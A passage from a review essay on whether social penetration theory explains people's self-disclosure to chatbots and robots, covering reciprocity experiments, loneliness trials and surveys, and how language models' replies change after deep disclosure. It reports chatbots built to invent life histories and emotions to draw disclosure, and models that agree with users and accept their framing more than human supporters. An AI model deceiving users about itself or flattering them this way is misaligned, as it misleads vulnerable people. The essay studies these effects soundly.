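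| Sumida and colleagues | Voice agent with a memory | 24 students | 10 sessions | Comfort with disclosing rose |
| Kian and colleagues | GPT-3.5, as a robot or a chatbot | 26 students | 2 weeks | Intimate replies rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot |

Disclosure to some machines deepens, but usually only a little. The studies with language models are much shorter than most friendships. If novelty keeps people talking for the first fortnight, researchers who run a five- or ten-day experiment will mistake its effect for a developing relationship. *Tailored to you* analysed only people who completed all five sessions, and about a tenth of participants dropped out, possibly because they enjoyed the conversations less.

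### Does a machine's disclosure draw one in return?

The second prediction, reciprocity, has some support from well before modern chatbots. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) reported an experiment in which consumers were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer if it gave information in return. The sequence of the exchange also mattered. In a second experiment, exchanging intimate information affected how consumers behaved in later interactions. Few people in 2000 are likely to have thought that a computer had anything private to reveal, so these results fit the computers-are-social-actors view, in which people return a disclosure out of habit.

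Yi-Chieh Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, compared chatbots that disclosed a lot, a little or nothing about themselves. The disclosures included invented life histories and emotions. Participants used the chatbots for journaling and to talk about ordinary and sensitive subjects. They disclosed more deeply to chatbots that disclosed more, and this effect lasted throughout the weeks-long study. They also enjoyed those conversations more and felt closer to the chatbot.

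In the next phase, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional with whom participants could share what they had written. Participants in each group kept disclosing to the chatbot as deeply as before. Another listener normally makes disclosure riskier, so trust in the chatbot may have carried over to the professional, as Yi-Chieh Lee concludes. Or participants may have assumed from the start that researchers would read their answers, in which case one more reader made little difference.

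Reciprocity could mean that people match the intimacy of what they hear, or only that any disclosure makes them more forthcoming. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these possibilities by assigning 372 people to one of four chatbots that discussed films and experiences of COVID-19. One disclosed only facts, one added opinions, and one added emotions as well. The fourth used a text classifier to estimate how deeply the user was disclosing and matched it. People disclosed more deeply when the chatbot consistently expressed emotions, and they also found it warmer and were more inclined to accept its recommendations.

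This supports matching, and suggests that a chatbot can set the level of disclosure instead of waiting for the user to do so. But the study counted expressions of emotion as the deepest kind of disclosure, whatever they were about. Someone who admits to being scared of horror films expresses an emotion but reveals little. The emotional chatbot also disclosed facts and opinions as well as emotions, so it gave people more kinds of material to respond to. Both conversations took place within about half an hour, so the study could not test whether the effect lasts.

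Machines can also draw disclosure without matching it. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* analysed 60 conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku. Participants disclosed more than Mitsuku did, shared more intimate things, and were more likely to answer a disclosure with one of their own. Mitsuku asked more questions, including more follow-up questions, and the more it asked, the more people disclosed. The questions may not have caused the disclosure, since talkative participants may have given Mitsuku more to ask about.

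The experiment with Korean children and the talking speaker "Bunny" supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues based Bunny's lines on two counselling techniques, in which the counsellor either describes a personal experience or responds to the client's thoughts or feelings. Both kinds of line worked, so showing interest in someone may produce much of the effect that researchers credit to reciprocity.

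It is also hard to separate the effect of reciprocity from that of time. In *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*, seven older adults had a robot at home for 20 days, and it talked about itself only in the last ten. The average number of interactions rose from 5.7 in the first ten days to 10.6 in the next ten, and the average total time rose from 113 to 256 seconds. The robot's disclosures may have caused the increase, but the theory also predicts that people will open up as they get used to a partner. The study had no second group whose robot never disclosed anything, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

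### When a machine confides too much

More disclosure by a machine isn't always better. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 university students complete a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a human or a machine. The counsellor either disclosed nothing about itself, shared some surface-level experiences, or shared deep emotions.

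Students' ratings generally rose with the depth of the counsellor's disclosures when it looked human. When it looked like a machine, they felt closest to it if it disclosed a little, and less close if it described deep emotions. Trust followed a similar pattern. The deeper disclosures made the machine-like counsellor seem less human, which statistically accounted for the lower ratings of intimacy and trust. Students did not consider these disclosures more inappropriate.

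If Rob had told Ines about his greatest shame on their first day at work, she might have backed away too, but she would probably have believed he felt ashamed. The machine-like counsellor seems to have had a different problem, because its claims drew attention to feelings people don't expect a machine to have. Waiting until the tenth conversation might make Rob's confession acceptable without making the machine's more believable. This explanation is tentative, since each student had one conversation, and Jang and colleagues measured how close students felt, not how much they disclosed.

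A made-up disclosure can still work if it is relevant. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people about a career worry and had GPT-4o invent five characters with a similar one. For someone worried about getting into AI research, for example, it might invent a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to get in. Each participant chose a character and talked to a chatbot that played it.

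Among the 170 people in the analysis, those who talked to such a character felt more rapport than those who talked to a chatbot with no character. Rapport was in between for a chatbot that made only brief, general disclosures, such as that it had felt the same way. The questionnaire described the partner as a "virtual agent", so participants presumably knew that the graduate didn't exist. They may have liked the character partly because they had chosen it, or because its story contained useful advice. But people don't seem to need to believe in a machine's past to respond to it.

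### A partner with nothing to lose

These experiments show that people respond when a machine appears to disclose something, but not that the machine has disclosed anything. Fox and Gambino (2021) argue in *Relationship Development with Humanoid Social Robots* that robots and chatbots don't meet the assumptions of social penetration theory, so researchers should not expect the theory to apply to them.

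Fox and Gambino first argue that machines don't fit the theory's onion model. A machine built for a few tasks has little breadth, and without values or a view of itself it has no depth. It can produce a sentence about its childhood, but it has no childhood to reveal. They conclude that such a sentence arguably isn't self-disclosure, so a person who responds with a real memory isn't taking part in a mutual exchange.

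They also argue that the theory's calculation of rewards and costs requires two parties who can gain and lose. Robots don't want anything, can't be dissatisfied and can't leave. Their users can therefore consider only their own interests, which friends can't do for long.

Suppose Rob tells Ines that he once lost an important client through carelessness. She could repeat it to their manager, so telling her shows that he trusts her. If a chatbot tells her the same story, it gives her nothing she could use against it. Its story is evidence only of how its makers or its instructions lead it to talk. If people reciprocate partly because the other person took a risk, the chatbot's disclosures should lose some of their effect once people think about them.

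Fox and Gambino explain why people in experiments reciprocate anyway. Strangers follow social conventions and keep to superficial topics, which a machine can imitate fairly easily, so a single session may look like the start of a friendship. Fox and Gambino predicted that over time people would notice that the machine didn't remember them.

This prediction fits what happened with Mitsuku, but it is now weaker than the rest of Fox and Gambino's case because they were writing about machines that mostly couldn't recall earlier conversations. InteLLA could remind people of what they had said the day before. The participants in *Tailored to you* disclosed more over time even to a chatbot that remembered nothing, although five days may not be long enough for the lack of memory to matter. Fox and Gambino's other arguments apply even to chatbots with better memory, because a chatbot that remembers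 everything about Ines still has no childhood of its own and risks nothing by inventing one.

They suggest that researchers either modify theories of human relationships or accept that these apply only to humans and develop new ones. One existing alternative is the parasocial relationship, a concept Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced to describe the real but one-sided attachment audiences form to people on television. A companion chatbot differs from a television presenter because it answers, as Hwang and colleagues point out. Users therefore get responses to what they disclose, even though the chatbot has disclosed nothing real.

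### Does it matter what the machine really is?

The main reply to Fox and Gambino is that people act on what they perceive. The forecasts and comparisons that the 1973 theory describes all happen in the speaker's mind. If Ines expects comfort from a chatbot and feels comforted, she has a reason to disclose more next time, whether or not the chatbot cares about her.

The theory already has to allow for this kind of mistake between people. If Rob had invented the story about the client to win Ines's confidence, she would probably still have responded to it, and the theory would have predicted her behaviour correctly until she found out. The theory can therefore still predict what people will do when a machine's disclosure is invented. In the study by Oh and colleagues, people felt rapport with characters they presumably knew were invented.

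But this reply defends the theory only as an account of one person's disclosures. Altman and Taylor also wanted to explain how two people get to know each other, which requires there to be something to know about each of them. The reply also makes the theory depend on people's beliefs about machines, which differ and can change during a conversation. A user who ignores the question of whether a chatbot has feelings may start thinking about it when the chatbot claims to be heartbroken.

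Skjuve's thesis concludes that relationships with Replika develop mostly as the theory predicts, with users feeling closer to Replika as they disclose more, but that the theory must drop its requirement that disclosure be mutual. The thesis also divides trust into a practical part and an emotional part.

### Which parts of the theory survive?

Of the theory's claims, the link between rewards and further disclosure holds up best. Students who enjoyed talking to InteLLA were more comfortable disclosing the next time, people who got bored with Mitsuku reported less disclosure, and perceived rewards and costs shaped what Replika users revealed. But the evidence is mostly correlational. An experiment could strengthen it by randomly making some of a chatbot's responses less satisfying and checking whether people withdraw from intimate subjects in the following days.

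The theory's claim that disclosure deepens gradually holds only for some machines and some people. Other people confide almost immediately, and others lose interest. The theory's account of breadth is less well supported, since Replika users sometimes discussed fewer subjects as the relationship matured. It is also unclear how closely disclosure and closeness are connected. Both rose in *Tailored to you*, including with the chatbot that had no memory, but people who used InteLLA became more comfortable disclosing to it without feeling more familiar with it.

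People tend to reciprocate, disclosing more to a machine that appears to disclose something first. But the evidence doesn't show that they need an equal exchange, because questions and interest in the person also seem to encourage disclosure. A fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that only asks questions, one that only discloses, one that does both, or one that does neither, and follow them for several months. Telling half of each group plainly that everything the chatbot says about its past is invented would show how much the effect depends on people not thinking about whether its disclosures are real.

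Disclosure to a chatbot does not lead to mutual penetration. In the stage that Altman and Taylor called stable exchange, two people can predict each other's feelings because each has confided in the other. A user may learn to predict how a companion chatbot will respond, but only by noticing patterns in its replies. The company that runs the chatbot can change those patterns overnight with an update, however much the user has disclosed.

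## How much do people confide in everyday use, and what follows?

In most experiments on disclosure to machines, researchers decide who talks to a machine and often what they talk about. In everyday life people decide both for themselves, so these experiments can't show how common confiding is. How common it appears also depends on whether researchers count people or messages. Someone who told a chatbot one secret last year counts as a person who has confided in it, even if all their other messages were about recipes and spreadsheets.

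### Many users, few messages

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and published the results in November 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 33 percent had used it as a companion. None of these figures measures confiding, because people can ask for advice on impersonal matters or use a companion chatbot for role-play. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI at most a few times in the past month.

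A survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life came closer to asking about confiding itself. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). That is at least a sixth of everyone surveyed. But almost everyone has some relative they would rather not confide in, and people who find it easy to confide in a chatbot may not do it often.

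Estimates of how many people use chatbots as companions can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one.

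Message counts give much lower figures. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Chatterji and colleagues analyzed more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages, compared with 28.8 percent for practical guidance, 24.4 percent for seeking information and 23.9 percent for writing.

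Many users may confide in ChatGPT even if only a small share of messages are personal. Suppose 100 people each send it 20 messages in a week, and 38 of the 2,000 messages (1.9 percent) are about relationships or personal reflection. Those 38 messages could have come from as few as two people or as many as 38, so anywhere from 2 to 38 percent of users could have confided that week. Over a year, the share could be higher.

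The 1.9 percent also leaves out what people confide during another task. A classifier that sorts messages by purpose would presumably count Ines's email about her medication as writing, and personal details are common in such requests.

On Character.AI, intimate subjects come up far more often. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 237 people donated 4,664 chat sessions, 80.3 percent of which included emotional or social support, such as talk about personal difficulties or health. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.9 percent, because sessions averaged about 100 messages and could count even if the subject came up only briefly. Romantic role-play appeared in 68 percent of sessions, so some of the difficulties may have belonged to a character rather than the user.

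Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. Even if only one in fifty of them confides in it, that is more than 20 million people.

### Better straight away

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Adam Miner and Jeff Hancock published an experiment on how disclosure affects the person disclosing. Ho describes it in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. The researchers had some participants talk about their feelings about a concern and others about their schedule for the day. They told some people in each group that their partner was a chatbot and the rest that it was a person. Everyone actually talked to a person, because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to emotional disclosure.

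People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner afterwards than people who talked about their schedules. They benefited and disclosed just as much whether they thought the partner was a chatbot or a person.

The researchers assigned both the subject and the label at random, so the experiment supports the conclusion that talking about feelings made people feel better than talking about a timetable did, at least for the moment. The evidence that the label made no difference is weaker. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports a sample of 98 people, or about 25 in each of the four groups. With groups that small, the researchers would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the labels in the benefit of emotional disclosure only if that difference exceeded one standard deviation.

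Like other Wizard of Oz studies, the experiment can't show how well a real chatbot would respond. Later experiments used real language models. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes a study in which researchers varied the instructions they gave a chatbot. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on people's loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it slightly. A single 15-minute conversation with a helpful, friendly and empathetic chatbot reduced it most, about as much as talking to another person did. In a further study, people had such a conversation every day for a week, with similar results.

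The comparison between the chatbots is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how people feel afterwards. It doesn't show how much of the relief came from disclosing anything, since a friendly chat about football might also make someone feel less lonely.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

If people feel less lonely after a chat, the effect may not last. Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks, long enough to look for lasting effects. They randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

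None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. Encouraging people to discuss personal subjects for a month had no detectable benefit or harm compared with having them discuss impersonal ones with the same chatbot. Because the subjects were assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups would have been evidence of cause. The trial can't show whether either group would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

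People who used ChatGPT more tended to have worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. This is only an association, because people chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have had more free time to use it. Heavy users also didn't necessarily disclose much.

### Do companions make people unhappy, or do unhappy people confide?

In a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users (β = −0.48). This gap was 0.38 larger for each additional standard deviation of disclosure. If the gap is 0.48 at the average level of disclosure, it would be 0.86 at one standard deviation above average and 0.10 at one standard deviation below.

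More intensive use of Character.AI overall was associated with higher well-being, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found for heavy use of ChatGPT. Only use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. However, the study measured intensity by how far people had made the chatbot part of their everyday lives, which people usually do with a hobby they enjoy.

Zhang and colleagues took all these measurements in a single survey, so the results show only that companionship, disclosure and low well-being occur together. Being unhappy or lonely may lead people to confide more, rather than the other way around. Suppose Ines feels terrible after a painful break-up and tells a chatbot about it every night. A survey that month would record high disclosure and low well-being even if the chatbot was helping her, because it wouldn't measure how she would have felt without the chatbot.

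Some of the team's results fit this reading. People with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship. The questions on well-being also covered loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone with few friends would tend to score badly on them whatever they told a chatbot. But network size was only weakly related to disclosure (β = −0.10). Together with age, gender and relationship status, it accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disclosure, so a lack of friends can't be the main reason some people confide more than others.

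The same question arises in the Gallup survey, where young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led to AI companionship, the companionship affected people's social lives, or something else explains both. Most of these young people had a strong in-person friendship. About 93 percent of the whole sample had at least one, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

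To see which comes first, researchers need to question the same people more than once. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who disclosed more at the start tended to disclose slightly more a year later (β = 0.14). How intensively they had used the chatbot at the start was a stronger predictor of later disclosure (β = 0.28).

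Early disclosure did not predict more intensive use, more companionship or a greater chance of still using Character.AI a year later. This fits poorly with social penetration theory, in which disclosure helps to build the relationship. Among these users, frequent contact seems to have come before disclosure more often than the reverse. But the two surveys were a year apart, so a relationship could have grown through disclosure and ended between them.

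The links with well-being were very small. After the team accounted for earlier well-being and later disclosure, how much people disclosed at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The team did find an indirect link. People who disclosed more at the start went on disclosing more, and those who disclosed more at the second survey had lower well-being. Through this link, a person who disclosed one standard deviation more at the start would score 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048).

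Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbot companions take the place of human company. People who disclosed more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the team accounted for time in person, disclosure no longer had a significant direct link with well-being. But all three measures in this analysis come from the second survey, so the same pattern could appear if people confide in a chatbot because they see fewer people and feel worse, for example after their friends move away.

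Hedrih describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness can lead people to use chatbots for companionship, which may then make them lonelier. Repeated surveys help show the order of events, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as an illness that first isolates someone and then gets worse.

### A month of personal conversations

Random assignment addresses the possibility that loneliness leads people to confide in AI, because lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group. The economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran such a trial in France in early 2026, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual.

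The group with daily conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that this group also spent less time with friends and family. Yet they found their conversations pleasant, and on average more so than the control group found theirs.

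In terms of social penetration theory, people would fail to forecast this cost, as they would a later data leak, because it doesn't show up in any single conversation.

The trial can show the effect of asking people to have these conversations, but not the effect of disclosure. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the economists said they would not collect the conversations and that participants would keep their own count of the days on which they had one. Participants could have discussed anything from a secret affair to their weekend plans, so the economists can't tell whether people who revealed more did worse, or whether anyone revealed much at all.

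The comparison also doesn't show whether the machine was the problem. The plan suggested that daily conversations could either help people express and work through their concerns or encourage them to dwell on their problems. The results fit the second possibility better, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". But writing about one's problems in a diary every day might do the same. The trial would have needed one group that kept a diary and another that talked to AI about impersonal subjects to separate these explanations. The effects may also be small, since the economists planned a sample large enough to detect differences of 0.06 of a standard deviation.

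UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a smaller study that did include a diary. Students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. The chatbot eased negative moods, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The chatbot's messages showed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. One of the researchers suggests that people also need the chance to give support. On this view, Ines may stay lonely however well a chatbot responds to her, because she can't support it in return.

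These findings fit the relief people in the Wharton experiments felt after 15 minutes, if that relief is real but temporary. They fit less well with the results from the week of daily conversations. The studies differ in length, in participants and in what they compared the chatbot with, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

AI may also affect loneliness without any confiding. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Of these users, 84.4 percent had used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help.

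If Ines asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet instead of asking Rob, she loses a chance to chat with him, even if she tells the chatbot nothing personal. Time spent talking to AI may therefore reduce people's contact with others whatever the topic, which makes it harder to blame disclosure for the loneliness in the French trial.

### How models respond to what people have told them

A disclosure can also affect the rest of the conversation, because a language model bases each reply on earlier messages as well as the latest one. This effect is hard to isolate in ordinary chat logs, since people who disclosed a lot a few minutes ago are often still disclosing a lot. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the current message the same and varying only the conversation before it.

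They based their method on social penetration theory and divided disclosure into four levels of depth. Their examples come from a simulated user who works in design:

- Level 1, public facts: looking at sketches for a new device
- Level 2, preferences and ordinary information about oneself: loving the feel of a prototype in the hand
- Level 3, personal meaning: wanting to be creative director but not knowing whether the attraction is the spotlight or the control
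- Level 4, emotional vulnerability: a tight chest before sending off work, and feeling like a fraud

A language model played all the users. Each user had one of six subjects, such as career or family, and one of seven vulnerabilities, such as shame or a fear of abandonment. For each pattern of disclosure, the team ran three conversations per combination of subject and vulnerability, or 126 conversations with each model tested.

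In one comparison, a user either worked up gradually from level 1 to level 4 or stayed at level 4 throughout. In another, the user either came down from level 4 to level 1 or stayed at level 1. The team then added the same new message to both versions of the conversation, so any consistent difference between the replies had to come from the earlier disclosures. Three language models scored the replies for 26 kinds of behaviour, including empathy, agreement and claims to be human.

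Across four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier conversation made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3 percent). It mattered most for whether a model accepts or challenges the user's view of a situation (framing), where the replies differed in 18 of 32 comparisons.

In one example, the user's latest message was about focusing on work and climbing. When the user had opened up gradually, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". When the user had been at the deepest level of disclosure all along, it described the same explanation as a "shield" against what the user was really feeling. The earlier disclosures suggested this, but the latest message did not. Either reply could be wrong, since a model can accept a poor excuse or read distress into a harmless hobby. The 18 differences show only that the earlier conversation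 affected the framing, and they may not all follow the pattern in this example.

Kwok and colleagues also tested which feature of the earlier conversation mattered. Changing the depth or timing of the deepest disclosure, or the order of the disclosures, made a significant difference in about 2 percent of comparisons or fewer. Changing both the depth and the number of turns spent at deep levels made a difference in 20.4 percent. They conclude that accumulated exposure to deep disclosure matters more than any single confession. But when they changed the average depth while keeping the deepest point and its position fixed, only 0.8 percent of comparisons differed. They acknowledge they can't tell whether depth, duration or how recently the disclosures came explains the result.

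The effects often outlasted the disclosure. In another test, users went from level 1 to level 4 and then returned to level 1 for four turns. At the end of the deep part, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed from the same combinations in conversations that stayed shallow throughout. Four turns later, 30 of the 38 still differed, although the typical effect had shrunk to 58 percent of its original size.

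In one of these conversations, a user working on a project told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user mentioned needing to find the project's marking criteria, the model advised them to stop and ground themselves if searching brought on another panic attack. If Ines had told Rob about her panic attacks and then asked him where to find the expenses form, he would probably have told her where it was without mentioning the attacks.

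To compare models with people, the team used a collection of conversations in which human supporters helped people with emotional problems. They looked for conversations with similar patterns of disclosure and compared the supporters' replies with those of eight models. On every pattern, all eight models showed more empathy and agreed with the user more than the supporters did. The table shows how many of the eight also differed significantly from the supporters in how their behaviour changed over a conversation.

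| Behaviour | Disclosure gets deeper | Disclosure gets shallower | Disclosure deepens, then gets shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreeing with the user | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validating feelings (ELEPHANT test) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validating feelings (AnthroBench test) | 7 | 4 | 6 |

For the first three behaviours, models differed from people more often when users stepped back from disclosure than when they opened up. The last row shows the opposite, even though it also concerns validation, so the pattern depends on how researchers define and score a behaviour.

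The team's examples illustrate such a difference. One human supporter told someone worried about failing a test that this was an "absolutely valid reason for anxiety", but when they later discussed the result, the supporter only asked what the score was. Before a user had disclosed anything deep, GPT-4.1 replied "Smart move!" to a remark about their tight budget. After a deep disclosure, it responded sympathetically to another remark about the budget and told the user not to lose heart.

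In Altman's revised theory, stepping back is an ordinary part of a close relationship. A friend who wants to talk about budgets for a while may not want more comfort, and a listener who keeps offering it makes it harder to change the subject. But someone who has just described panic attacks may be glad that the listener hasn't forgotten. Kwok and colleagues say they don't know whether users would find such replies attentive or unnecessary.

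This study cannot show how real people would respond, because its users were simulated. They also followed a fixed pattern of depth whatever the model replied, so the warmth of a reply could not affect how much they disclosed. Three of the four models in the main experiments also scored the replies, so they sometimes judged their own. To learn how a model's memory of one disclosure affects the next, researchers would have to give real people replies that either return to an earlier disclosure or leave it alone, and then see what they choose to say.
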